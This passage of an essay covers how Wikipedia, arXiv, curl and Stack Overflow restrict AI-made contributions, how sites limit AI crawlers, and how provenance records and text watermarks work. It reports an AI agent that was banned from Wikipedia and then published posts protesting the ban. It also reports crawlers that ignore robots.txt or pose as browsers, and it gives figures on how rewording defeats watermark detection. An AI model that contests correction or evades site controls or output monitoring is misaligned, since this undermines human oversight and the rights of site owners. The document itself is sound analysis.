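Wiki Education, an American non-profit that teaches students and academics to edit, brings in about 19 percent of the English Wikipedia's new active editors, so it can study a large group of newcomers whose work it knows. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, which it published in January 2026, describes how its staff ran all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged 178 articles, none of them created before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles against their sources.

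The staff expected to find invented references, but only 7 percent of the articles had any. More than two-thirds had a fault that is harder to see, a plausible sentence citing a real and relevant source that does not contain the claim. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault. An administrator looking for impossible references would therefore miss most of the problems, which limits how much the speedy-deletion rule can help. The staff spent far longer repairing the articles than they think the writers spent producing them. When the staff proposed some of the worst articles for deletion, other Wikipedia editors objected.

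From the autumn of 2025, Wiki Education checked its participants' edits almost as they made them and emailed anyone whose text the detector flagged. Of the 6,357 new editors that term, 5 percent added flagged text to live articles, compared with the 25 percent or so that staff had expected from the earlier trend. Because the 25 percent was a forecast, some of the difference may have other causes. Some participants may also have learned to disguise AI text, and Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), a follow-up six months later, acknowledges that there is no good way to count what the detector misses. Most of the alerts came from early exercises and drafts, so staff could reach many people before they had added anything to an article.

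### arXiv, curl and Stack Overflow

arXiv is a server where researchers, especially in physics, mathematics and computer science, post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators look over what arrives. They used to decide case by case whether to admit review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view. Since late 2025, authors in computer science have had to prove that a journal or conference has already accepted such a paper after peer review, and The Decoder reports that arXiv will probably reject it otherwise. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that generative AI had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new research. Many of the reviews, in a phrase of arXiv's that 404 Media quotes, were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

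Under this rule, nobody at arXiv has to work out whether a chatbot wrote a paper. But researchers who write good surveys now have to wait for a journal or conference to accept them before posting them. The rule also saves moderators' time partly by shifting work to peer reviewers, most of whom are volunteers too.

The rule covers only two kinds of paper in one field, and AI-written submissions kept rising. By July 2026, according to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv had made clear that authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension. Thomas Dietterich, one of its moderators, has said that after the suspension, these authors will have to get each paper through peer review before arXiv will host it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, sets the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that do not exist or a chatbot's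 note reminding the author to fill in the real numbers. Wikipedia's administrators look for much the same evidence before a speedy deletion. On both sites, the harshest measure applies to people who plainly did not read what they submitted.

curl is a free program for moving data across the internet, and a great deal of other software depends on it. From 2019, the project paid rewards for reports of security flaws, more than $90,000 in all. Daniel Stenberg, who leads it, wrote in July 2025 that about 20 percent of that year's reports were AI junk, and that only about 5 percent of all the reports had turned out to describe a real flaw. Each one occupied three or four people for half an hour or more. With three people at half an hour each, the team spent 30 hours of work per real flaw. If 15 percent of reports are real, which is closer to the rate in earlier years, it takes 10.

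Stenberg had already tried asking reporters whether they had used AI, and banning those who sent junk. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. Anyone can still report a flaw, so the project's boundary remains open, but the change removed the payment that encouraged careless reports. It also took income from honest researchers who did this for a living. In the spring, Stenberg reported that the junk had mostly given way to a flood of good reports, many of them made with AI, which took up hours of each day. It is impossible to say how much ending the payments contributed, because AI models were getting much better at finding flaws in the same months.

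Stack Overflow's moderators banned answers written by ChatGPT in December 2022, within a week of its release. They said the answers were often wrong, usually looked right and took almost no effort to produce. The moderators are unpaid and elected by the site's users, but a company owns the site. In May 2023 the company told them to stop removing answers and suspending people over suspected AI use in nearly all cases, because it believed they were punishing innocent users. Many moderators went on strike in June and returned in August, after agreeing with the company on what evidence they could act on. The ban stayed in place, but it could do little about the fall in new questions, since restricting answers doesn't encourage people to ask questions.

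### When "made by AI" does not mean "bad"

curl's figures show how far apart these two categories can be. If a fifth of the reports in 2025 were AI junk and a twentieth were real, then three-quarters were neither. They were wrong, but Stenberg did not put them down to AI. Then in September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of suspected flaws found with AI tools, and the maintainers made about 50 fixes from it. A ban on AI-made reports would have kept out that list and let most of the bad reports in.

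The evidence from Wikipedia, including the two-thirds failure rate, favours a ban much more strongly. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Oliver Wunsch, an art historian at Boston College whose students edit Wikipedia, also reports finding some failure of sourcing in every passage that the detector flagged. But flagged text is not a fair sample of AI-assisted writing. A pasted chatbot answer is easy to catch, while one that someone has rewritten sentence by sentence with the sources open may well escape. The link between AI and bad sourcing is therefore probably weaker in unflagged text.

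A ban can still make sense when some of the banned text is good, because someone has to work out which text is good. Suppose that a sound article saves a volunteer the 5 hours it would take to write one, and that checking an AI-written article takes 3 hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 3 in 5 of these articles are sound. By Wiki Education's figures, fewer than 1 in 3 are. Its staff think that checking takes far longer than doing the research and writing themselves. If it takes 6 hours, checking isn't worthwhile even when every article is sound.

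The solution is to make contributors check their own text. When Wiki Education's detector flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the person who added it to quote, for each claim, the paragraph in the source that supports it. If the person can, the text may go back, even if AI wrote it. The reviewer only has to compare each claim with a paragraph. If that takes an hour per article, reviewing is worthwhile once 1 in 5 articles is sound.

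The English Wikipedia's general rule has a similar structure but is harsher. Editors who are reasonably certain that a model wrote something may remove it without pointing to any particular error, and whoever wants it restored must show that it complies. According to the information page, editors are very often not certain. The page also asks people to mention AI use in the summary of each edit, but the removal rule discourages them from doing so, because disclosure gives patrollers the certainty they need to remove the text, while people who don't disclose will often go undetected.

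In 2026, Wikipedia editors banned an AI agent that had been writing articles, including one on Constitutional AI. The agent then published blog posts complaining about the ban. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes one in which it insisted that its edits "cited verifiable sources". Even if they did, editors had grounds for the ban, because Wikipedia has long required a human to get approval for an automated program and to supervise it. With no person answerable for the edits, volunteers would have to check every one of them.

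A boundary rule based on a contribution's origin would do the most harm in mathematics. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* in Quanta Magazine. If arXiv refused papers with AI contributions, it would lose about half of the new work in a field where readers can check a proof regardless of who or what found it. Instead, arXiv holds the named authors responsible for the whole paper. Mathematicians can therefore be open about using AI, unlike Wikipedia's editors.

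Some communities ban AI contributions for reasons that better AI would not remove. The council that runs Gentoo, a version of Linux, voted in April 2024 to refuse all contributions made with AI tools. It was worried about quality, but also about copyright and the ethics of the companies behind the tools, two objections that apply even to flawless code.

### What lets a community act

These groups are far larger and looser than an irrigation community, and most of their members never meet. But they share three features with it, to different degrees.

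| | How well members are known | What they are making | Who can remove a contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Pseudonyms, with a public record of every edit | Articles that readers can check against sources | Any editor can remove text, and administrators can delete pages |
| arXiv | Named authors | A record of current research | Moderators and staff |
| curl | A small core team, and reporters who may be strangers | Secure, working software | The core team |
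| Stack Overflow | Pseudonyms, with a public score | Correct answers for programmers | Elected moderators, within limits set by the company |

A contributor can be known by an account name alone. On Wikipedia, a volunteer who finds one bad article can check everything else the same account has added. A suspension from arXiv hurts because scientists can't easily change their names. The curl project's bans were weaker because a stranger who wants a reward can return under another name.

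Members who share a purpose can test a contribution without knowing who or what wrote it. They can check whether a source supports a claim, or whether a reported flaw in curl is real. These tests are slow, which is why communities look for shortcuts such as origin, but they help settle arguments. Wiki Education had the most success with doubtful instructors when it discussed sources and didn't mention the detector. Many students swore that they had written the text themselves, and many instructors changed their minds once they tried to find the claims in the sources.

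A community's power to remove content can depend on the site's owner. Stack Overflow's moderators had to strike to keep that power, but at Wikipedia protests were enough. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, began testing AI-written article summaries in June 2025 and halted the plan within the month after editors objected. Ostrom's seventh principle is about governments leaving users' rules alone, but online the company or foundation that runs the servers often has the government's role.

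AI text also enters Wikipedia through the sources its editors cite. The French technology magazine Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (November 2026) reported that Wikipedia had found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. Since September, a filter on the English edition has checked for citations of this kind. Editors can remove the references, but they can't stop the sites from publishing.

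## Boundary rules on taking: crawlers, opt-outs and paid access

Wikipedia's editors limit what people may add, but anyone may copy the result. Copying used to need few rules because it leaves the text intact and because the heaviest copiers, search engines, sent visitors back. AI companies request many pages for each visitor they send back. Site owners have responded with rules on who may copy from a site, how fast, for what purpose and sometimes at what price. These are more like the rules on Valencia's canals than Wikipedia's limits on what people may add.

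### What robots.txt can and cannot do

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages, stores their contents and follows their links to more pages. AI companies use crawlers to gather training data and to index pages for AI search. They also use fetchers, which collect a page when somebody asks a chatbot about it. OpenAI's programs for these three jobs are called GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User.

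Since 1994, site owners have been able to leave instructions for crawlers in a text file called robots.txt. The file lists crawlers by name and states which parts of the site each may visit. An owner who enters the name GPTBot and the line "Disallow: /" is asking OpenAI to take nothing for training, and a separate entry can let OAI-SearchBot in. An entry for "*" covers every crawler that the file doesn't name. Many owners also ask crawlers to wait between pages.

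The official standard for robots.txt says its rules are "not a form of access authorization", and *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the phrase to make the same point. The file works only if a crawler's operator has programmed the crawler to read and follow it. To single out a crawler, the site owner must know its name, and the crawler must identify itself by that name. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a paper on contract law, concludes that ignoring the file is not clearly illegal.

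European law gives an opt-out more weight. Botero Arcila explains in *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?* that the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Research organisations and cultural institutions have a separate exception for scientific work. AI companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have also promised to publish which crawlers they use and how these handle robots.txt, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

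### Full connections at Wikimedia

When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan on Wikimedia's sites. Network traffic doubled, some of the Wikimedia Foundation's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. The Foundation normally has room for such surges, but crawlers had taken up much of it. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that the bandwidth used for images, video and other media had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting pictures for AI models.

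Crawlers are expensive to serve because of how the Foundation stores pages. Its regional data centres keep copies of recently requested pages, and these usually meet human readers' needs because readers tend to want the same pages. Crawlers request everything, including pages that nobody has opened for months, and those have to come from the core data centre. Bots accounted for about 35 percent of pageviews but at least 65 percent of the most expensive traffic. If the two figures are comparable, an average bot view caused nearly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as an average human view (65/35 divided by 35/65).

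Hosting capacity, unlike text, is subtractable, because a reader can't use a connection that a crawler is using. Open-source projects have the same problem and less money, and Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) points out that lawsuits are not a practical option for them.

One Wikipedia editor thought the Foundation was partly to blame. Developers can download Wikipedia's text in bulk, which puts little strain on the servers, but the Foundation had offered no public bulk download of its media files for over a decade. Anyone who wanted millions of pictures had no way to get them without straining the servers. Mueller replied that crawlers also took material available in bulk, because their operators prefer one tool that works on every site. Both can be right, and a bulk download of the pictures would have helped to show how much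 of the traffic came from people with no alternative.

In March 2026 the Foundation began to limit requests to its APIs, which other programs use to fetch its data. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) sets out the tiers. Anonymous programs, which sent about a third of the requests, get a low limit. Programs that identify themselves get a higher one, and bots that a wiki community has approved are exempt. Heavy commercial users can buy access through Wikimedia Enterprise. This is a boundary rule much as Ostrom described it, because it separates recognised members from strangers and the Foundation can count what each takes.

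It can't keep out every heavy user. In October 2026, the Foundation reported that some of OpenAI's "rogue" agents had visited millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of data queries in May, possibly causing a partial outage of the query service for Wikidata, its database of facts. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), OpenAI was working with the Foundation to analyse what happened.

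### How many sites refuse, and who complies

Longpre and colleagues first documented the spread of restrictions on web crawlers in 2024. Among the sites behind widely used training datasets, they found that restrictions had risen quickly within about a year, and that OpenAI's crawlers were restricted most often. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, 10.6 percent of the million most popular websites barred OpenAI's GPTBot entirely, and 9.1 percent barred Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Fewer sites, 6 to 6.5 percent, barred the programs that fetch pages for AI search or to answer a user's question. Some news sites barred every well-known AI crawler except that of a company with a licence to their content.

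Sites that depend on being found are less likely to block AI crawlers. Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 startups in October 2026. Of these, 18 blocked any training crawler, 3 blocked a crawler for AI search, and 467 did not mention AI crawlers.

The best controlled test of compliance is by Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. They changed a busy university website's robots.txt file every two weeks. One version asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, another to keep to a single folder, and the last to stay out altogether. Eight search and archive bots were exempt from the last two versions. The table gives the share of behaviour that complied.

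| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds | Keep to one folder | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Browsers run by software | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average over all types | 62% | 31% | 26% |

The first column overstates the bots' compliance, because many already waited that long between visits before anyone asked them to, and a bot that came only once counted as compliant. The averages also hide sharp differences between companies. GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed the instruction to stay out every time, while PerplexityBot obeyed it in 20 percent of its requests and Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, in 3 percent. Some apparent breaches may come from other bots using a well-known bot's name.

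*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) earlier found a similar division. Seven crawlers from well-known organisations followed robots.txt, Bytespider read it but ignored it, and 20 of 23 third-party crawlers never fetched it.

The AI assistants' perfect score in the last column comes from a single bot, ChatGPT-User, and is out of date. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up their own web pages and asked AI services questions about them between September and November 2026. ChatGPT-User never requested robots.txt. OpenAI now says in its documentation that the rules "may not apply" because a person starts each visit. Anthropic's fetcher had read the file within the hour before 99.9 percent of its page requests. The test pages did not bar anyone, so the study doesn't show what either fetcher would do at a closed site, but a fetcher can't follow a file it doesn't read. The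 exemption matters more as these fetches increase, and they grew more than fifteenfold on one large network during 2025.

OpenAI's fetcher identifies itself by name, but requests from Elon Musk's company xAI looked like those of an ordinary web browser. They came from more than a thousand networks, with a median of six requests per question. Chen and colleagues could trace them only because they had put a different tag in the web address for each service. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes another way to catch unnamed crawlers, which is to plant unique codes in a page and check whether they turn up later in a chatbot's answers. Most site owners have neither the time nor the skill to do this.

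In May 2025 Wikimedia noticed a surge of apparently human readers, mostly from Brazil, and improved its bot detection. After it reclassified the bots it had counted as people, human pageviews were about 8 percent lower than a year before, according to a statement quoted by FlowingData (2025).

### Blocks, bills and licences

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large number of websites, so it can block crawlers before they reach a site instead of only asking them to stay away. According to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, it began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new sites in July 2025, unless the owner chose otherwise. In September 2026 it widened the default to cover training crawlers and AI agents on pages with advertisements, while still allowing search crawlers. eWeek's *Deadline Set* notes that Cloudflare judges a crawler by everything its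 owner uses it for. A company that uses one crawler for both search and training therefore has a reason to split it in two.

Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl system also lets site owners require crawlers to pay for each page they access. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) describes a newer version that covers datasets and other services as well as pages and takes payment in stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money. This version was in a closed trial by October 2026.

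Chen and colleagues found a weakness in any charge per visit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI store the pages they fetch and use the copies to answer other people, in some cases for a day or more. If a site charges 1 cent per fetch and one stored copy serves 500 people who ask a chatbot about the same page, the site earns 1 cent instead of 5 dollars. The site could charge 5 dollars per fetch, but then a historian's program that needs the page once would also have to pay 5 dollars.

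Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) offers a way round this. AI companies report how often they use a publisher's work, and Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on. But unlike Valencia's farmers, who can watch each other, publishers have to trust the AI company's count, because nobody outside the company can see how often it reuses a stored page.

Some cooperation between the two sides has begun. Cloudflare's chief executive says OpenAI pays for hints about when pages change (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). With these hints, a crawler need not keep revisiting a page to check whether it has changed.

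Other schemes try to improve the instructions that sites give crawlers. A group of publishers and websites including Reddit and Yahoo launched Really Simple Licensing in September 2025. It lets an owner point from robots.txt to a machine-readable licence, which can allow free use, require credit, or set a price per crawl or per answer. A collective negotiates for its members, as collecting societies do for songwriters.

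The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which made robots.txt a formal standard, has a working group that aims to create a common vocabulary for AI preferences, so that an owner can permit search and refuse training without naming every crawler. Related work at the IETF would have crawlers sign their requests cryptographically, so that giving a false name would be useless. Cloudflare already offers a line for robots.txt that states preferences by purpose, and Mehri and colleagues found it on 26 of their 569 sites.

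Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known licences for sharing work freely, announced its own scheme, CC signals, in June 2025. It lets the holder of a collection ask AI developers to give credit, support the holder, or give something back to the wider commons. The existing licences cannot express these requests well because, as Noroozian and colleagues observe, Creative Commons designed them to spread work and they do not distinguish between purposes of use.

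| Rule | Who is bound | How anyone notices a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Operators who choose to comply, with some legal force in the EU | Server logs, if the crawler gives its real name | Usually nothing, sometimes bad publicity or a lawsuit |
| Cloudflare's blocks and charges per visit | Any crawler that Cloudflare recognises at a site it protects | Automatic detection | The crawler doesn't get the page |
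| Pay Per Use | AI companies that join | The company's own reports | The publisher goes unpaid |
| Really Simple Licensing | Companies that accept a licence | Logs, audits or copied text in answers | A claim under the licence or copyright law |
| IETF preferences | Operators who choose to comply | Much as with robots.txt | Much as with robots.txt |
| CC signals | Developers who accept the norm | Public scrutiny | Loss of goodwill |
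| Wikimedia's limits and paid service | Everyone who uses its interfaces, and customers by contract | The servers count requests | Slower access, or the contract's remedies |

Rules have dependable consequences only when a server or network enforces them, which depends on recognising the visitor. Courts have not settled whether an AI agent has to identify itself. In August 2026, a US appeals court set aside a retailer's injunction against a shopping agent. The dispute centred on the developer's decision not to announce it as an AI agent (summarised in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, 2026).

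### Enclosure

Scholars use "enclosure", the term for English landowners fencing off common grazing land, to describe closing a shared resource to people who depend on it. Blocking AI crawlers can do this by accident. Noroozian and colleagues warn that robots.txt is too crude to express what owners want, and that a ban meant for AI companies may also block researchers, web archives and museums. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) lists 71 domains whose owners block every robot.

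Researchers have used Common Crawl's archive to measure AI text on the web, but AI companies also train on its snapshots. Among the startups that Mehri and colleagues studied, 13 blocked Common Crawl's crawler and 11 blocked GPTBot. The difference is too small to be meaningful, but these owners evidently treat the archive like an AI company. If they let it crawl their sites, AI companies could get from the archive what the owners had refused them directly.

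Restrictions on crawlers also change the mix of sites that remain open to them. Reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, and they keep updating their rules, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025). A developer that obeys every robots.txt file and can't afford licences will therefore collect a worse sample of the news than one that pays or ignores the rules. Longpre and colleagues raised the same concern about open-source training data in general. Firms that collected their data before sites added these restrictions have a further advantage.

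Prices also favor wealthier users. At a tenth of a cent per page, the 5.1 million pages that Visokay and colleagues sampled to measure AI text would cost 5,100 dollars, and three billion pages would cost 3 million dollars. A leading AI company could easily pay 3 million dollars, but a 5,100-dollar bill would stop many academic projects.

None of this rules out boundaries. Botero Arcila distinguishes two schools of thought about the commons. Ostrom studied communities that had members and could keep others out. A later school, associated with the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, studied resources such as free software and the internet's protocols, which work because everyone may use them on the same terms. Open resources can still carry obligations, and some software licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Botero Arcila suggests similar duties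 to give back for AI developers, with heavier ones for the largest. Such a rule would not affect the historian. Wikimedia's limits are similar, because they depend on how much a program takes and whether its operator says who they are.

### Openness or payment

Members of the Creative Commons community have made the fullest case for openness. CIP's *AI and the Commons* describes a structured consultation in 2023 in which they disagreed about a good deal. Some wanted Creative Commons to act as a watchdog over AI companies, and others wanted a share of the benefits when proprietary models use their work. The resulting principles nonetheless treat a right to opt out as the most the law should grant. If developers had to ask first, much of the commons would become unavailable, because copyright lasts a long time and nobody manages most works, so there is often no one to ask.

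Strict limits on downloads would also weaken the "right to fork", which lets anyone who thinks the Foundation has gone wrong copy the whole encyclopedia and start again elsewhere. The editor who complained about the missing bulk downloads believes this right is very likely a major reason why Wikipedia has no advertisements. The right protects editors only while copying everything remains practical.

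Publishers and Cloudflare argue that AI companies should pay for the content they copy. They say search engines copied pages but sent readers in return, while AI companies copy pages without sending readers. Cloudflare has an obvious interest, since it runs the system that handles the payments. Still, a Pew Research Center study cited by Chen and colleagues found that Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1 percent of the time.

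Wikipedia's measured loss is smaller than that figure suggests. Researchers at the University of Washington found that Google's AI summaries cut its visits from search by about 5 percent, according to Southern's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (2026). Google disputes the measure. The 8 percent fall in human pageviews is a broader figure, which Wikimedia attributes to social media as well as AI. A news site that depends on advertising may well have lost more, and it has no donors to support it.

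Wikimedia takes a position between the two. It keeps its content free to copy, asks AI companies for credit, and wants those that take it on a large scale to use the paid service. Fastly, another company that carries web traffic, quotes this last request with approval. Charging for capacity is easier to justify, since crawlers use bandwidth that somebody has to buy. Charging for the text is meant to keep people writing, and whether it does depends on who gets the money. A newspaper can use it to pay reporters. Wikipedia's articles have no single owner and volunteers write them, so payments can keep the servers running but may do little to attract new editors.

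## Monitoring with marks: signed provenance records and watermarks

Limits on what people may add or copy work only if somebody can notice a breach. Valencia's farmers can see who is holding up the water, but a reader usually can't see whether an AI model made a picture or a paragraph. Marks supply that information at the source. A company can attach a provenance record, which is signed data about where a file came from and how it has changed. It can also embed a watermark, which is a pattern in the content itself that a detector with the right key can find. AI detectors such as Pangram work without marks, so they can only guess whether AI made something.

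Under Ostrom's fourth principle, monitors are users themselves or answer to users. Signed records come fairly close to this because anyone can check them, while text watermarks are much further from it because the companies that produce the text also hold the keys needed to check for them.

### How a signed record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the main open standard for provenance records, which it calls Content Credentials. Adobe, the BBC and several camera makers use it, according to *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026).

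When a company signs a picture that its AI model generated, its software first writes a set of assertions, which are separate statements about the file, such as that a generative model created it. One assertion contains a hash of the picture, a short string of characters calculated from its data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash. The software then gathers a hash of every assertion into one document, called the claim, and signs it with a private key that only the company holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. That key comes in a certificate from a certification authority, which confirms whose key it is. The C2PA's trust list names the authorities whose certificates are accepted.

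Each link exists because the previous one is easy to fake. If somebody alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the assertion. They can rewrite the assertion, but then it no longer matches the claim. They can rewrite the claim too, but they can't sign it without the private key. If they sign it with their own key, the certificate doesn't lead back to an authority on the trust list.

When a person edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new record with its own signature and keeps the old one inside it. A reader can then follow the file's history back to its origin. A valid signature shows who vouches for the statements and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they were true, so the system depends on signers to write accurate statements and protect their keys.

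The C2PA's conformance programme tries to ensure this. Companies apply with a camera or software, and the programme assesses it against the standard and security requirements. Products that pass go on a public list and can get certificates from the authorities on the trust list. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that the company had joined the list, and argued that conformance gives platforms a trusted way to read the records and pass them on.

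### Nikon revokes its certificates

Even so, people have forged images that carried valid signatures. The authority that issued the certificate can then revoke it before it expires. heise's *Photo news* compares this with the padlock in a web browser, which also relies on a certificate that the issuer can revoke.

On 27 August 2025 the camera maker Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign photographs as they were taken. Photographers had to request a certificate through Nikon's online service and load it onto the camera. Eight days after the release, Nikon confirmed a fault in the signing function and suspended the service. By the third week of September it had revoked every certificate it had issued up to then, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports.

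Revocation takes effect only where a checking tool looks up whether a certificate is still valid. Adam Horshack, who discovered the fault, showed that several checking sites kept accepting the false images, so a complete repair also required changes to tools that Nikon does not control. In a Spanish irrigation community, everyone who needs to know hears that the court has ruled against a farmer, whereas each piece of checking software has to get the revocation separately.

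Photographers who had done nothing wrong also lost the credentials on their genuine pictures. In principle, revocation can be more selective. If a record has a trusted time stamp, a checker can keep accepting signatures from before the problem began. But Nikon's fault was in the first version of the service, so there were no earlier signatures to preserve.

Signed records are lost much more often than they are forged. According to OpenAI's announcement, uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can all remove them. OpenAI therefore also embeds SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, in the pixels of its images. The watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, but it can carry far less information than the signed record.

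### Hiding a key in the choice of words

For text, the watermark has to be in the words, because someone who copies a paragraph from a chat window leaves any attached file data behind.

A language model writes one word at a time. (Strictly, it picks tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) It gives each possible next word a probability, and a random number settles which word it uses. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces its own method back to a proposal that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made in 2022, which replaces this random number with one calculated from a secret key. The key and the last few words of the text together give every candidate word a number *r* between 0 and 1. Without the key, these numbers look random. If *p* is the word's probability, the model then picks the word with the largest value of

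*r*^(1/*p*)

Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", and the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4. The key gives "grey" an *r* of 0.5 and "overcast" an *r* of 0.7. The scores are 0.5^(1/0.6), about 0.315, and 0.7^(1/0.4), about 0.410, so the model writes "overcast", which has the higher score. If the preceding words were different, the same key would produce different values of *r*, and "grey" might score higher.

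The rule doesn't change the model's odds. Picking the largest *r*^(1/*p*) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(*r*)/*p*, which for a random *r* behaves like the wait for a bus that comes at random, on average *p* times an hour. If one line runs 0.6 buses an hour and another 0.4, the first bus to arrive belongs to the first line 60 percent of the time. So the rule still picks "grey" 60 percent of the time over many different contexts. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The game is just as random for the players, but someone who knows pi can work out afterwards where the moves came from.

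To check a passage, the detector uses the key to recalculate *r* for each word in it and adds up −ln(1 − *r*). The word "overcast" contributes about 1.20, while "grey" would have contributed 0.69. In text written without the key, the average contribution is 1. In marked text it is higher, because the model tends to choose words with a large *r*. If the model always chooses between two equally likely words, the average is 1.5.

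A single word can't show whether a passage is marked, but the difference in scores adds up over many words. A hundred unmarked words score about 100 in total, give or take 10, and a hundred marked words score about 150, give or take 11. With the threshold at 125, the detector wrongly flags about 1 percent of unmarked passages and catches nearly all the marked ones. With only 25 words, a detector set to keep false alarms at 1 percent misses about half of the marked passages.

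In real prose, many words are not free choices. If only one word in ten is a free choice, a marked passage of 100 words scores about 105, which is impossible to tell from chance. The passage would need 10,000 words to stand out as clearly as before, because a signal ten times weaker takes a hundred times as much text. A detector that knew which words were free choices could ignore the rest and would need a passage of only about 1,000 words. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed detectors that weight words in this way.

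*A Watermark for Large Language Models*, the 2023 paper that set off much of this research, describes a cruder method. At each step, the key divides the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, and the model raises its scores for the favoured ones. With the settings in one of the paper's examples, favoured words that would together have had a 25 percent probability end up with about 71 percent. The detector only has to count the favoured words. The signal is strong, but changing the model's probabilities can make the text slightly worse.

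### SynthID-Text and Claude

An awkward side effect of Aaronson's rule is that the same prompt and key always produce the same answer (*MirrorMark*, 2026). SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Claude uses in its own version, keeps some randomness in the process.

The model draws several candidate words according to its own probabilities, with repeats allowed, and a knockout tournament selects one. In each round, a new score for each word is computed from the key and the preceding text, and the higher-scoring word in each pair advances. Three rounds need eight candidates. To test a passage, the detector recalculates the scores of the words that appear in it and averages them.

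One tournament round shows why the mark depends on how much choice the model had. Suppose scores are 0 or 1 and ties are settled by chance. If two words are equally likely and only the second scores 1, the first wins only if the model draws it twice, so its chance falls from 50 to 25 percent. If the first word has a probability of 94 percent, it still wins 88 percent of the time (0.94 squared). BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text* likewise explains that a nearly certain word fills almost every place in the tournament and wins whatever its score.

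Three kinds of text therefore carry little signal. Short text contains too few word choices for the signal to add up. Factual text often allows only one acceptable word. Anthropic's example is a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". When Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation in someone's draft, nearly every word is the person's, so only the corrections can carry the mark.

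In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) measured watermark detection on two models that anyone can download and run. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked text, it caught 39 percent of marked prose passages that were 200 tokens long (roughly 150 words) and 56 to 59 percent of those that were 400 tokens long. On computer code it did barely better than chance, because code leaves a model few choices about what to write next and most of the samples were short. Between 25 and 31 percent of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

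These figures probably understate what a company can do, because the three researchers used the basic detector and Google has also released one that learns from examples. But *TextSeal* (2026) reports that the trained version worked much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text and needed retraining for every new setting. Choosing a different watermarking method doesn't remove the problem either. *EntroBench*, by Qin, Tu and colleagues, compared eight methods on more and less predictable text, and none performed consistently across both.

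OpenAI developed a method, textGrain, that also preserves the model's word probabilities and leaves more randomness in its word choices. Its detector found the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages about psychology and 95 percent of 400-token ones, again with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics. Most importantly, detection drops to 17 percent after 25 percent of the words change (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID, but has given no figures. The textGrain results aren't comparable with those of Nemecek and colleagues, who used different models and text.

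### What European law requires

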